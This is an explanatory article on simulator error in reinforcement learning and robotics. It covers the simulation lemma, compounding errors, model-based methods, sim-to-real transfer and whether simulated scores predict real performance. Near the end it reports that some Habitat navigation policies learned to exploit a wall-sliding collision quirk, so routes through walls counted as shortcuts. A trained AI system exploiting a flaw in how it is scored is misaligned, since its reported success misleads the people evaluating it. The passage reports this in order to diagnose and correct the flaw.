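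Suppose one cup in five is wet. A wet cup slips in 5% of steps and a dry one never slips. Engineers grip many cups for one step each, find that 1% slip, and build a simulator without wetness in which every cup slips with probability 1% at each step. The simulator's slip rate is exactly right for freshly gripped cups. Yet gripping is worth 50.25 in the simulator and about 83 in reality, because the dry cups never slip. The lemma still holds, but it doesn't apply to this comparison. The worn gear that Muratore and colleagues suspected of widening the gap in their pole-balancing experiment would be a feature like wetness.

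Parikh and colleagues analyse simulators that average over a hidden variable in this way. Their simulator matches the historical data exactly but goes wrong when the hidden variable's distribution shifts. If half the cups were wet instead of a fifth, gripping would be worth about 58 in reality, even though wet and dry cups would each behave as before.

### Why a large bound need not mean a large loss

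The bound holds even for the worst pair of environments with errors of a given size. The cup example would reach it only if all the misplaced probability moved the policy from a state that gives the maximum reward forever to one that never gives any, and a simulator's errors need not follow that pattern.

If the arm can pick up a dropped cup within ten steps, dropping it loses just under 10 points instead of 100. The middle sum in the classical proof depends on the spread between the policy's best and worst states, so with the simulator's error unchanged at ε_T = 0.02, the same proof gives a bound of about 9.5 instead of 99.

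A simulator's error can also be close to its maximum without reducing performance. Dann and colleagues describe an environment with a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static almost never predicts the next image correctly, so its ε_T is close to the maximum of 2, but the omission is harmless.

Trying to predict such details can even do harm. Lee and colleagues construct a case with two programs that succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3. Each program's log records whether it succeeded, along with ten yes-or-no entries that have no bearing on success. Each of these ten is "yes" with probability 0.1 for the better program and 0.9 for the worse one. A model that must use one probability for all eleven entries in a program's log fits the data best with about 0.16 for the better program and 0.85 for the worse, so it picks the worse program every time.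 The same kind of model picks the better program if it fits only the success entry.

Bozkurt and colleagues give a bound that excludes irrelevant errors. They replace ε_R and ε_T with D, the most that the simulator's errors in any one step can change the sum of that step's reward and the discounted value of the next state, using the simulator's state values. Errors in simulating static on a television, for example, add nothing to D because they don't change that sum. The loss from using the simulator's best policy is then at most 2D/(1−γ). Computing D requires the real transition probabilities but not the policy that is best in the real environment.

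A simulator with very few errors can still be useless. Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, describes a grid where the only reward lies behind a row of obstacles with a single gate. The simulator's only error is to show an obstacle in place of the gate. Every policy therefore scores zero in the simulator, which gives no clue to where the gate is, so the agent has to try the real obstacles one by one. Jiang proves that even when a simulator is wrong about only one action in one state, the number of real attempts needed can grow with the number of states. He also derives a version of the lemma that weights each error by how often the policy encounters it, so errors in states the policy never visits have zero weight.

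## Do small errors compound over long tasks?

The simulation lemma allows for the worst case, in which a simulator's one-step errors add up over the whole task. In many tasks, the errors fade instead. Whether they add up or fade depends on the task and the policy as well as the simulator.

### Growing and fading errors

Suppose a simulator misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step. By the overlap argument, the chance that a simulated run has diverged from the matching real one is at most about 39% after 50 steps (1 − 0.99^50) and about 63% after 100. These are upper limits because the runs can match again after diverging. If the arm drops the cup only in simulation and then picks it up again, the two runs may match from then on.

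For quantities such as position and speed, the size of the error matters too. Take a system described by one number x, such as how far a pole leans from upright, and let each step multiply x by a, so that x′ = ax. If the simulator adds 0.01 too much at every step, its error after n steps is

0.01 × (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹),

because every later step multiplies the earlier errors by a.

| a | Error after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
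|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A policy can move a system from the first row to the last. Suppose the pole tips over with a = 1.1 and a motor can push it back, so that x′ = 1.1x + push. If a developer records the pushes from a real run and replays them in the simulator, each step still multiplies the existing error by 1.1. If the policy instead sets each push to −0.2x using the current x, each run follows x′ = 0.9x (plus the simulator's extra 0.01) and the error levels off at 0.1. The simulator is equally inaccurate in both cases, so feedback and stability matter as much as accuracy.

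In learned simulators, errors can grow or shrink over a run. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared several of these models and found that the error of one, MoSim, started low but grew exponentially with the length of the run. In a task where a spinning object slows down, errors shrank over time, probably because an object at rest is easy to predict.

In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) replayed one 450-step sequence of actions 1,000 times in a learned model of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The predictions spread out and lost the rhythm of hopping. Yet when the policy ran in the model, its rewards correlated closely with those it earned in the original environment. Janner and colleagues attribute this to the short simulated runs they used in training. Feedback may also have helped, since the policy could react to each predicted state, while the replayed actions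 were fixed in advance.

### Linear or quadratic growth

Luo and colleagues describe the worst case as growing with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), while Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as linear, because the two use different units for the same lemma.

With ε_T = 0.0002, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the effective horizon from 100 steps to 1,000. The classical bound rises a hundredfold, from about 1 to about 100. But the maximum value also rises, from 100 to 1,000, so the bound grows only from 1% to 10% of the maximum. Jiang adds that linear growth is the best possible in general, and that many methods that learn without a simulator do no better.

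### Why learned simulators often do worse

Learned simulators still have a reputation for compounding errors badly. Jiang suggests that the cause is often how developers train them. The lemma requires a small transition error. Given enough data, developers can achieve this by training a model to output probabilities that make the recorded next states as likely as possible. Deep-learning researchers more commonly train a model to output a single next state and penalise its distance from the recorded one.

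Suppose a cup balanced on a ridge falls 10 cm to the left half the time and 10 cm to the right otherwise. The single prediction with the smallest average squared error is the midpoint, where the cup never lands, so its transition error is 2, the maximum. At the next step the model has to continue from a state that never occurs in its training data. Jiang cites work by Erik Talvitie in which models trained on raw pixels generated configurations that the real system could never produce, after which errors often compounded badly.

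Distance is a good enough measure of prediction error where nearby states have similar values. If the values of two states never differ by more than L times the distance between them, a prediction that is off by a distance d changes the value by at most Ld. Jiang gives the example of standard linear control problems, where the value changes smoothly with the state. The value changes abruptly when a cup is at the edge of a shelf, because moving it a few millimetres can make it fall.

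Feeding a model's predictions back into it can also reduce accuracy over long horizons. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) compared text-based models that shared the same underlying network, data and training recipe. Models that never took a predicted state as input were more accurate over long horizons than models that built each prediction on the last one, and the difference persisted as training improved. When a false fact was planted in the predicted state, the models that built on earlier predictions kept carrying it forward, while its effect faded in the others.

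### Training moves the policy away from the data

Where the classical lemma needs the largest error anywhere, Janner and colleagues use an average. Their ε_m is the average share of misplaced probability in the situations that the data-collecting policy encounters, taken at the worst time step. A developer can estimate it by testing the model on recordings kept out of training. A second number, ε_π, measures how far the new policy has moved from the data-collecting one, as the largest share of action probability that differs in any state. For rewards between −1 and 1,

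real value ≥ simulated value − 2γ(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)² − 4ε_π/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.99, ε_m = 0.001 and an unchanged policy, the simulator overrates the policy by at most 19.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100. The limit rises to 59.8 points if the new policy shifts 0.1% of its action probability, and to about 420 if it shifts 1%, which exceeds the scale's 200-point range.

The simulator's errors influence how training changes the policy. Suppose a robot's recordings contain only slow lifts of a cup, so the model has to predict what happens in a fast one without data. Training steers the policy away from fast lifts if the prediction is too pessimistic and towards them if it is too optimistic, so the policy drifts towards actions that the simulator overrates and has little data about. A robot that keeps collecting data will try the fast lift and drop the cup, and retraining can then correct the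 model. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studies the harder case of *offline* learning, where the recordings are fixed and the model can't be corrected this way.

The lemma overestimates the error that unfamiliar actions cause. Janner and colleagues trained a model on one policy's data, then kept improving the policy and tested the model on each later version without retraining the model. The model's error rose as the policy moved further from the original, but it rose more slowly when the model had trained on more data.

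### Predicting several steps at once

Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, train one function to predict the state after one action, another to predict the state after two, and so on up to H. Every prediction starts from the same real state, so the model never receives a predicted state as input, although the policy still uses predicted states to choose its actions.

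In the bound for a one-step model, an error at step h counts H − h times, once for each remaining step, while in the bound for the multi-step model, each error counts once. Over eight steps, the weights add up to 28 for the one-step model and 7 for the multi-step model.

A multi-step model improves on a one-step model only if predicting eight steps ahead is not much harder than predicting one. Luo and colleagues warn that it may be much harder, because the combined effect of many actions can be far more complex than the effect of one. Even with only two possible actions, there are 256 sequences of eight. Asadi and colleagues tested look-aheads of up to eight steps on three small control tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. Over 100 runs, the multi-step model consistently matched or beat the one-step model. Training H functions takes H times as much computation as training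 one, but the total running time less than doubled.

### Short runs from real states

Janner and colleagues' own method, MBPO, keeps the one-step model but runs it only briefly. It picks a state that the agent actually reached, simulates k steps from there under the current policy, and repeats this many times. The recorded states already include late stages of the task, so the model never has to simulate its way to them. After some rearrangement, their limit on how much this procedure overrates a policy is

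2 × [γᵏε_π/(1−γ)² + kε_m′/(1−γ)],

where ε_m′ is the model's average error under the current policy. Longer runs shrink the first part, which comes from relying on states that an older policy visited, and enlarge the second, which comes from the model. One more step lowers the total as long as γᵏε_π is larger than ε_m′. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.02 and ε_m′ = 0.018, the best length is 11 steps. If ε_m′ is larger than ε_π, the best length is zero, and the bound gives no reason to use the model.

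The experiments used the physics engine MuJoCo in place of the real world. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 steps in the environment as a leading method without a model did after 3 million. On Hopper, runs that lengthened from 1 step to 15 during training worked best. One-step runs kept much of the benefit, 200-step runs did worse, and 500-step runs were too inaccurate to learn from effectively.

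The drawback of a short run is that it ends with an estimate of all the reward still to come, which can also be too high. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that discounting gives this estimate less weight as the run gets longer. With γ = 0.99, it keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only 13% after 200. Their method trains several models and ends a run when the models disagree too much, which routinely allowed runs of 64 to 512 steps. Across 33 datasets, it performed about as well as the leading cautious methods and set new records on seven. Versions with short runs failed because they severely overestimated values.

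*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) also found that longer simulated runs produced better robot policies within the range it tested. One possible reason is that a longer run is more likely to reach the success that earns the reward. However, one of the models it compared gave severely corrupted predictions by step 100. Luo and colleagues describe runs of under ten steps in earlier work, but those short runs suited particular models and methods and are not a general rule.

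### Penalties for unfamiliar actions

MOPO, Yu and colleagues' method, lowers the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

penalised reward = r − λu,

where u estimates the model's error for a given state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised value in the model cannot exceed its real value. A high score would then guarantee real performance at least as good. In practice MOPO trains several models, each of which predicts its own margin of error, and uses the largest margin as u. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate carries no guarantee.

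*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter rule than MOPO. If it cannot certify an action's predicted result as accurate, the action leads to an extra state called HALT, where the policy receives a large negative reward forever. MOPO's milder penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to states the data covers well.

Yu and colleagues' results show that MOPO's penalty can help or hurt. In one test they took recordings of a simulated cheetah running and changed the reward to favour jumping. MOPO's policy scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded attempt and 2,971 for MBPO, which has no penalty. On Hopper recordings that included many from a fully trained policy, MOPO scored 24, MBPO averaged 56 with large variation between runs, and imitating the recordings scored 112.

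A penalty also discourages good actions that are missing from the data. Kidambi and colleagues' bound on the lost value includes a term that depends on how soon the best policy would do something unfamiliar. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, that term is 181 out of a possible 200 if this happens at step 10, and about 10 if it happens at step 300. Ni and colleagues give a simpler example with two slot machines, where all the data comes from one that pays out half the time. An agent with a heavy enough penalty never tries the other machine, however well it pays, while an agent without a penalty tries it briefly and loses little if it is worse.

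### Predicting the reward without the steps

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that several remedies reduce compounding but none eliminates it. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed skipping the intermediate steps. Their *World Reward Model* takes a task and two machine-learning programs that an agent wrote for it, and returns the probability that each would score higher than the other if run, without predicting how either would run.

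Lee and colleagues show that, for rewards between 0 and 1, simulating a run of H stages can misjudge a program's value by up to Hε_sim plus the error of the final scoring, where ε_sim is the largest share of probability misplaced in any stage. With 50 stages and 1% of probability misplaced in each, the simulation alone can add an error of up to 0.5. Predicting the value directly adds no error term that grows with H, but the prediction's own error isn't guaranteed to be small. They also prove that no simulated run can improve on the best possible direct choice, because the simulation uses only the task and code, which the direct predictor also has. Real models fall short of the best possible choice, so working through the steps may still help them.

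Lee and colleagues trained a model called ForeCritic on 5,000 pairs of programs, each labelled with the program that had actually scored higher. On 12,438 other pairs, it picked the better program 79.4% of the time, up from 54.5% before this training. General-purpose language models were correct on 53% to 62%. On the 501 pairs in which both programs were new to it, ForeCritic was correct 71.5% of the time. Lee and colleagues then added ForeCritic to three agents and ran each agent on ten tasks. Two of the agents, AIDE and ML-Master, had previously run every candidate program, while the third, ForeAgent, had used a language model to choose.

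| Agent | Time per task before | Time with ForeCritic | Score before | Score with ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 3,164 s | 725 s | 0.600 | 0.599 |
| ML-Master | 3,711 s | 497 s | 0.616 | 0.609 |
| ForeAgent | 4,111 s | 884 s | 0.527 | 0.607 |

Speed alone did not produce these results. With another fast selector, which was right on only 56% of pairs, all three agents scored lower than before. Each average comes from one run per task, so small differences in score could be due to chance.

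The experiments are stronger evidence for training on real outcomes than for skipping the simulation. Lee and colleagues trained ForeCritic on 5,000 real comparisons, but did not train the general-purpose models or a step-by-step simulator on the same data. All 26 tasks in the main test also appeared in ForeCritic's training, so its accuracy on new kinds of tasks is less certain. On 91 pairs of newly written programs from another source, ForeCritic was right 70.3% of the time and a general-purpose model 63.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

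A model trained only to predict rewards can also have errors that training it to predict each next state would reveal. Jiang describes a task where an agent repeatedly chooses left or right, and only the last choice matters, with left earning 1 and right earning 0. A faulty model predicts every reward correctly except for the sequence of all rights, for which it predicts 100. If the task has 20 steps and the recorded choices are random, that sequence turns up about once in a million attempts. The model's reward predictions therefore look perfect, but a policy trained on them would choose right every time and earn nothing. A model trained to predict each next state needs far less data to avoid this mistake, because both choices always lead to the same state. It can also be reused when the reward changes, while a reward predictor has to be retrained. Yu and colleagues, for example, used recordings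 of running to train a simulated cheetah to jump.

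## What do physics simulators leave out, and how do robots trained in them cope?

A physics engine calculates motion from masses, forces and contacts, so it can run without recordings of the real system. Its results can still be wrong, because its equations simplify the physics and because the values people supply, such as masses and friction, may be inaccurate.

### One time step

Most robot simulators go through the same stages in every time step, as Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*. One example is a 0.3 kg cup resting on a table, simulated with a time step of 0.01 seconds.

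1. The engine calculates how fast everything would be moving at the end of the step if nothing touched. Gravity would give the cup a downward speed of 0.098 metres per second.
2. It searches for shapes that touch, overlap or nearly touch, and records where they meet and in which direction they push on each other.
3. It solves for the contact forces and corrects the velocities. Here the table's upward force cancels the downward speed.
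4. It moves every body by its new velocity times the length of the step. The cup stays where it is.

The third step uses the equation

new velocity = velocity without contact + G × force × time step,

where G converts forces into changes of velocity. For a single cup, G is 1 divided by the mass, so −0.098 + force × 0.01/0.3 = 0, and the force is 2.94 newtons, the cup's weight. When several fingers hold the cup, each force also changes the velocity at the other contacts, so the engine has to find all the forces together.

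Contact forces should obey two rules. First, they must keep bodies from moving into each other, and they can push but not pull, and only where the bodies touch. Second, friction can be at most μ times the force pressing the surfaces together, where μ, the coefficient of friction, depends on the materials. Below that limit the surfaces stick, and when they slide, friction is at the limit and opposes the motion.

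### Contact and friction

A wrong value of μ alone can make a policy fail. Suppose two fingers squeeze the cup from opposite sides. Friction must support the cup's weight of 2.94 newtons, so each finger must press with at least 2.94/(2μ) newtons. That is 1.84 newtons if μ is 0.8, as in the simulator, but 2.94 newtons if μ is 0.5 in reality. A policy that learned to hold the cup in simulation with 2 newtons per finger, perhaps because the reward penalises effort, would drop the real cup.

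The rules themselves are also hard to apply. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 learning methods for robot hands, mentions that a rod sliding on rough ground can have no consistent solution, or more than one. MuJoCo and Drake therefore solve a relaxed version that always has exactly one solution, but Beker and colleagues warn that sliding objects then lift slightly off the surface and objects that should stick creep. The gap under a sliding object is about μ × sliding speed × time step, where μ is the friction coefficient. For a cup sliding at 0.2 metres per second with μ = 0.5 and a step of 0.01 seconds, the gap is 1 mm. Bullet and PhysX instead simplify the limit on friction, which should be the same in every direction, to a pyramid. If the pyramid limits two perpendicular directions separately, friction along the diagonal can be up to 41% too strong.

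Some engines also let bodies overlap slightly when they press together, by an amount that depends on a stiffness setting. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that this softness can describe a rubber fingertip better than a perfectly rigid model. But in a tight-fitting assembly task, it can let a part slide into place where the real one would jam, so the policy gets no practice at freeing a jammed part.

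To detect collisions quickly, physics engines also often replace a detailed shape with a convex one, which has no hollows or holes. A single convex shape around a mug fills in both the bowl and the opening in the handle, so a simulated finger can't pass through the handle even though the rendered image shows a hole there.

### Motors, materials and sensors

Aljalbout and colleagues pair each of the things simulators commonly leave out with the failure it causes. The table adapts their list.

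| Missing or simplified | What the policy learns wrongly |
|---|---|
| Motor lag, dead zones and communication delays | To make rapid corrections that arrive late on the real robot, which then shakes or overshoots |
| Bending and deformation | To handle cloth, cables or its own flexible parts as if they kept their shape |
| Wear and heat | To rely on joints behaving as they did when new |
| Sensor errors that persist or depend on the situation | To treat errors as random flicker that soon averages out |
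| Real lighting and texture | To recognise objects by visual details that the real camera image lacks |

A policy can fail completely on a real robot if the simulator leaves out the timing of the motors' movements. Wong and colleagues cite an assembly experiment in which a policy succeeded in half of its real attempts when the simulator modelled this timing, and in none when it didn't.

Differences between rendered and real images can matter as much. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to estimate a cube's orientation from rendered images. When every training image had the same lighting, colours and camera positions, the network's average error was 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. After training with varied images, it was 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° on real images.

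The effects of hardware changes are harder to isolate. When Akkaya and colleagues reran an earlier policy that turned a block in a robot hand, its average fell from 18.8 consecutive successes to 4.0. They presume that changes to the robot and simulator since the original test caused the drop, but they didn't separate the effect of those changes from chance, and each average comes from only about ten trials.

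### Fitting the simulator to the robot

The most direct remedy is *system identification*. Engineers send the same commands to the real and the simulated robot, record both movements, and adjust the simulator's parameters until the recordings match as closely as possible. Akkaya and colleagues did this for a five-fingered robot hand moving freely. The recordings also revealed an error that adjusting parameters could not fix. In the old simulation, two joints of each finger moved by about the same amount, while on the real hand the lower joint bent first. The team added a simulated tendon and pulleys, then fitted the parameters again, and performance improved significantly.

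This takes time on the real robot, and engineers may have to repeat it after a repair. A good match also covers only the movements they recorded. A simulated hand that moves correctly in the air can still have the wrong friction at its fingertips.

### Training in many simulators at once

Domain randomisation, which Muratore and colleagues used for their ball and pole, needs less precise measurement. For each uncertain property, the developer only has to choose a range wide enough to include the real robot's value.

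Wide ranges can make a policy too cautious. If the developer lets μ vary from 0.2 to 1.0 because nobody has measured the cup, a policy that can't tell how slippery a cup is must press with 7.4 newtons to hold all of them safely. That is two and a half times what the real cup needs, and perhaps enough to crush a paper one. The same caution can make a walking robot slower than its hardware allows. Wide ranges also slow training, because an untrained policy may fail in most versions and get little reward to learn from.

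Akkaya and colleagues reduced the training problem by widening the ranges automatically. Training starts in one simulator with measured values. The program then sets one property to the edge of its current range and tests the policy. The range grows if the policy does well and shrinks if it does badly. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams.

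They compared this with fixed ranges on the block-turning task, where a perfect score is 50 successes in a row. Each average comes from 500 simulated and 10 real trials.

| Ranges | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by hand, 14 days of training | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, 14 days of training | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fixed ranges came from the earlier project, and nobody had retuned them for the changed hand. The comparison is therefore a better measure of how much hand-tuning the automatic method saves than of how well fixed ranges can work.

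The Rubik's cube was the harder test. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy had to carry out the turns with one hand. The team started from a solved cube and scrambled it, which takes the same skill as solving it. In 10 trials, the best policy completed at least half of a standard scramble six times and the whole scramble twice. Those trials used sensors inside the cube to measure the angles of its faces. When the policy had to rely on cameras for the angles instead, it completed half the scramble twice and never completed the whole scramble.

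The only real data were the joint recordings used to calibrate the hand and a rough calibration of the cube. Neither the policy nor the vision network trained on real attempts. Using so little real data required a great deal of computing, since the policy practised for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. At full scale, training used 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each.

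### Learning what the equations miss

Some parts of a robot are easier to record than to describe. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues faced this problem with ANYmal, a four-legged robot that has a spring between each motor and its joint, and control software that adds delays. The team moved the robot's feet up and down at many speeds while people pushed it, and recorded the commands, the joint movements and the resulting torque, or turning force. Because all 12 motors produced data at once, less than four minutes of recording yielded more than a million samples.

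A small neural network then learned to predict the torque from the last few joint positions and speeds. The team added this network to an ordinary physics engine, which simulated the legs and the ground. They trained walking policies in this simulator in at most 11 hours on a single desktop computer. They also varied the robot's masses and dimensions across 30 simulated copies.

Policies trained with ideal motors, which respond instantly, fell before completing a single step, as did policies trained with a conventional motor model that the team had tuned for more than a week. A policy trained with the learned motor model ran the robot at 1.5 metres per second, compared with 1.58 in simulation and a previous record of 1.2. Another policy got the robot back on its feet from all nine random fallen positions tested. The policies kept working for more than three months, even after engineers fitted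 a drive with a spring three times as stiff.

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, applied the idea to the simulator's remaining errors. They trained a racing policy in simulation, then flew it around the real track. External cameras measured the drone's true position, while its own sensors recorded the data it would rely on in a race. The team fitted one model to the difference between real and simulated forces and another to errors in the drone's position estimates, then added both to the simulator and continued training there.

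The drone, called Swift, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time. It raced on the track where the team had collected the data, and the pilots had a week to practise there. Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with a typical 220 for expert pilots, though its camera refreshed a quarter as often as theirs. A learned error model is reliable only in conditions like those in its data. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift can fail if the lighting changes, whereas human pilots cope well.

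### Rebuilding a real scene

Developers can also build the simulated scene from photographs or video of the real one. Software reconstructs the shapes and appearance of objects, then identifies which parts can move, such as doors and drawers. A person or program then has to assign weights and friction. Aljalbout and colleagues report that the methods for finding moving parts still leave a considerable gap. A photograph also doesn't show whether a mug is full, so objects in a realistic-looking scene can still behave wrongly.

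*AffordSim* (2026) reconstructed a real arm's workspace in this way, then used the arm to test policies trained entirely on simulated data. The best of five policies succeeded in 25% of attempts overall, with 40% for placing a banana on a plate and 10% for hanging a mug on a rack. Each task's figure comes from ten trials. The tasks that were hardest on the real arm were also hardest in simulation, so much of the failure probably came from weak policies, which a more accurate scene would not have fixed.

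### Adapting on the real robot

A policy with memory can adjust to the robot while controlling it. Akkaya and colleagues tested this in simulation by timing the hand as it flipped the cube onto another face. Later flips took about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first. When the researchers wiped the policy's memory partway through, the time jumped and then fell again. Adapting this way can reduce the excess caution that randomisation causes, because a policy that detects a good grip doesn't have to squeeze as if every cup were slippery. The policy needs some experience before it can adapt, though, and the real hand seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial.

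If no setting of the simulator matches reality, the robot may have to keep training after deployment. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) had a robot arm push a puck to a target. The policy that solved the task in simulation failed in all six real trials. The researchers then used the simulator to train a set of policies that pushed the puck in many different ways. Running these on the real arm produced varied data, whether or not they solved the task, and a policy trained on that data succeeded in all six trials. The method requires real attempts, many of which fail, so it suits pushing a puck on a table better than racing a drone.

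### Is transfer solved for walking but not for handling objects?

*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) states a common view: simulation has transformed legged locomotion, with widespread industrial use, but handling objects within a robot's hand remains difficult. The difference has physical causes. A grasp has many lasting contacts, all close to slipping, on an object much lighter than the hand, and Abuelsamen explains that these conditions make contact forces hard to calculate. In one test, MuJoCo's own developers closed a simulated arm with 35 degrees of freedom around a capsule and looked for the largest time step at which each of four engines could still hold it. These time steps differed by up to a factor of 500. In another test, the choice of contact model hardly affected how a simulated four-legged robot walked on flat ground, although differences appeared on rough, slippery ground.

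Engineers can also measure a robot's body in advance, but not every object it will meet. In *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, Collins, Howard and Leitner (2018) recorded a real arm with motion-capture cameras and repeated its movements in several physics engines, mostly at their default settings. Some engines reproduced the arm's movements closely, but the researchers concluded that simulating interaction with objects, which they tested by having the arm push a cube, remained unsolved.

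Some handling tasks now transfer well from simulation to real robots. *DexSim2Real* (2026) uses a large pretrained model to guide the choice of randomisation settings. Its success rate at stacking objects fell from 93.1% in simulation to 85.7% in reality, compared with a fall from 88.5% to 58.3% with ordinary randomisation. Its average success rate over six real tasks was 78.2%. *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026) divides the job between a policy trained in simulation, which chooses where to touch an object, and a controller, which moves the robot and repeatedly recalculates its plan. On real hardware, this system pushed most objects to their targets every time and succeeded in 88% of attempts at the hardest task, compared with 35% for a single policy trained to do everything.

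Training in simulation can transfer even to a robot that bends. *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026) approximated a flexible, tendon-driven robot in a rigid-body engine. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 73% of attempts at each of two tasks, grasping an object and operating a switch. In reality, it succeeded in 76% of grasping attempts and 78% of switch attempts. Each task had just over 20 real attempts, so the slightly higher real success rates could easily be chance, but a large gap between simulation and reality is unlikely.

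*Zero-HLM* (2026) trained humanoids to walk and handle objects at the same time, fine-tuning the same robot model on either 100 simulated or 100 real demonstrations. Averaged over three real tasks, the model succeeded in 43.3% of attempts with simulated data and 46.7% with real data. When the researchers moved the robot's starting point, the table or the objects, a policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 69% of attempts, compared with 23% for the one trained on 100 real demonstrations. The greater quantity and variety of the simulated data explain at least part of that lead, but simulation is useful because it can provide both. In the unchanged setting, both 100-demonstration policies failed more than half the time, so the simulator was not the only obstacle.

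Locomotion is solved only under certain conditions. ANYmal couldn't take a step until its simulator included a realistic motor model. *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) later showed the same kind of robot climbing onto a platform 0.9 metres high, with its motors at their limits. But the differences between contact models matter again on slippery ground, and soft ground changes shape underfoot, which simulated rigid bodies can't do.

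Grasping is harder to transfer than walking on average, as is commonly thought, but the kind of contact is a better guide to difficulty than whether a robot walks or grasps. Transfer works best when contacts are few, objects are rigid and small errors don't matter, or when the robot can correct its errors as it goes. It remains weakest for tight-fitting assembly, for cloth, cables and food, and for tasks that depend on touch. In Abuelsamen's survey, only 8 of the 113 methods used touch sensors on the real hand, and most of those reduced the readings to contact or no contact. None of the 113 reported how far a simulated fingertip sank into the object it was gripping, so readers can't tell how many of the successful grasps in simulation depended on physically impossible overlap.

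## Do scores in simulation predict how real robots perform?

Developers also use simulators to decide which policy to put on a robot. For this purpose, a simulator needs high *predictive validity*, meaning that its scores accurately predict scores in reality. Researchers measure this by running the same policies in both settings and comparing the scores.

### Correlation and reversed pairs

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, r. When each policy's simulated score is plotted against its real score, r is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 if they show no linear trend and −1 if they lie on a falling straight line. A simpler check is to count the pairs of policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. Simulator One, the invented example that inflated every score but kept the order, has an r of almost exactly 1 and no reversed pairs. Simulator Two, whose average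 gap was zero, has an r of −0.89 and reverses five of its six pairs.

Ranking two nearly equal policies in the wrong order does little harm, so Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed a measure that accounts for the size of the mistake. The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) takes, for each policy, the largest difference in real performance between it and any other policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies. A perfect ranking scores 0, and Simulator Two scores 0.25, or 25 percentage points.

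Including a few policies of very different quality can make r misleadingly high. Suppose three decent policies succeed in 70%, 65% and 60% of real attempts but in 60%, 65% and 70% of simulated ones. The simulator ranks them in reverse order, and r is −1. Adding a barely trained policy that succeeds 5% of the time in both settings raises r to 0.96, although the simulator is still useless for choosing among the three decent policies.

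Chance differences can also produce a low r in a good simulator if all the policies are about equally good. Small sets of policies make estimates of r imprecise. With five policies and a measured r of 0.9, the standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.99.

### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested Habitat, a simulator used in a navigation competition that year. The task was to reach a point at a given distance and direction and stop within 20 cm of it. The team trained nine navigation models in simulation, varying their sensors and training settings. They set up cardboard obstacles in a real room in three arrangements, scanned each in 3D, and loaded the scans into Habitat. Every model attempted each of five routes per arrangement three times in the real room and three times in the simulated copy.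 The real half of these 810 runs took about 40 hours.

Under the competition's settings, nearly every model succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. It was 0.603 for SPL, a score that also rewards short routes by multiplying each success by the shortest possible distance divided by the distance travelled.

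One cause was how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, which is common in video games because it makes steering smoother. The real robot's bump sensors made it stop. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, so a slide around a corner could count as a shortcut through the wall. Some models had learned to use these shortcuts.

Kadian and colleagues then searched for the test settings that gave the highest correlation. They kept the models and the real results the same and tried eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements, each with sliding turned on and off.

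| Measure | Competition settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs in the wrong order by SPL, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

The best settings had no sliding and no movement noise. The competition had not used noise either, so switching off sliding accounts for the whole improvement. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their noise model, which came from measurements of this type of robot, didn't match real conditions.

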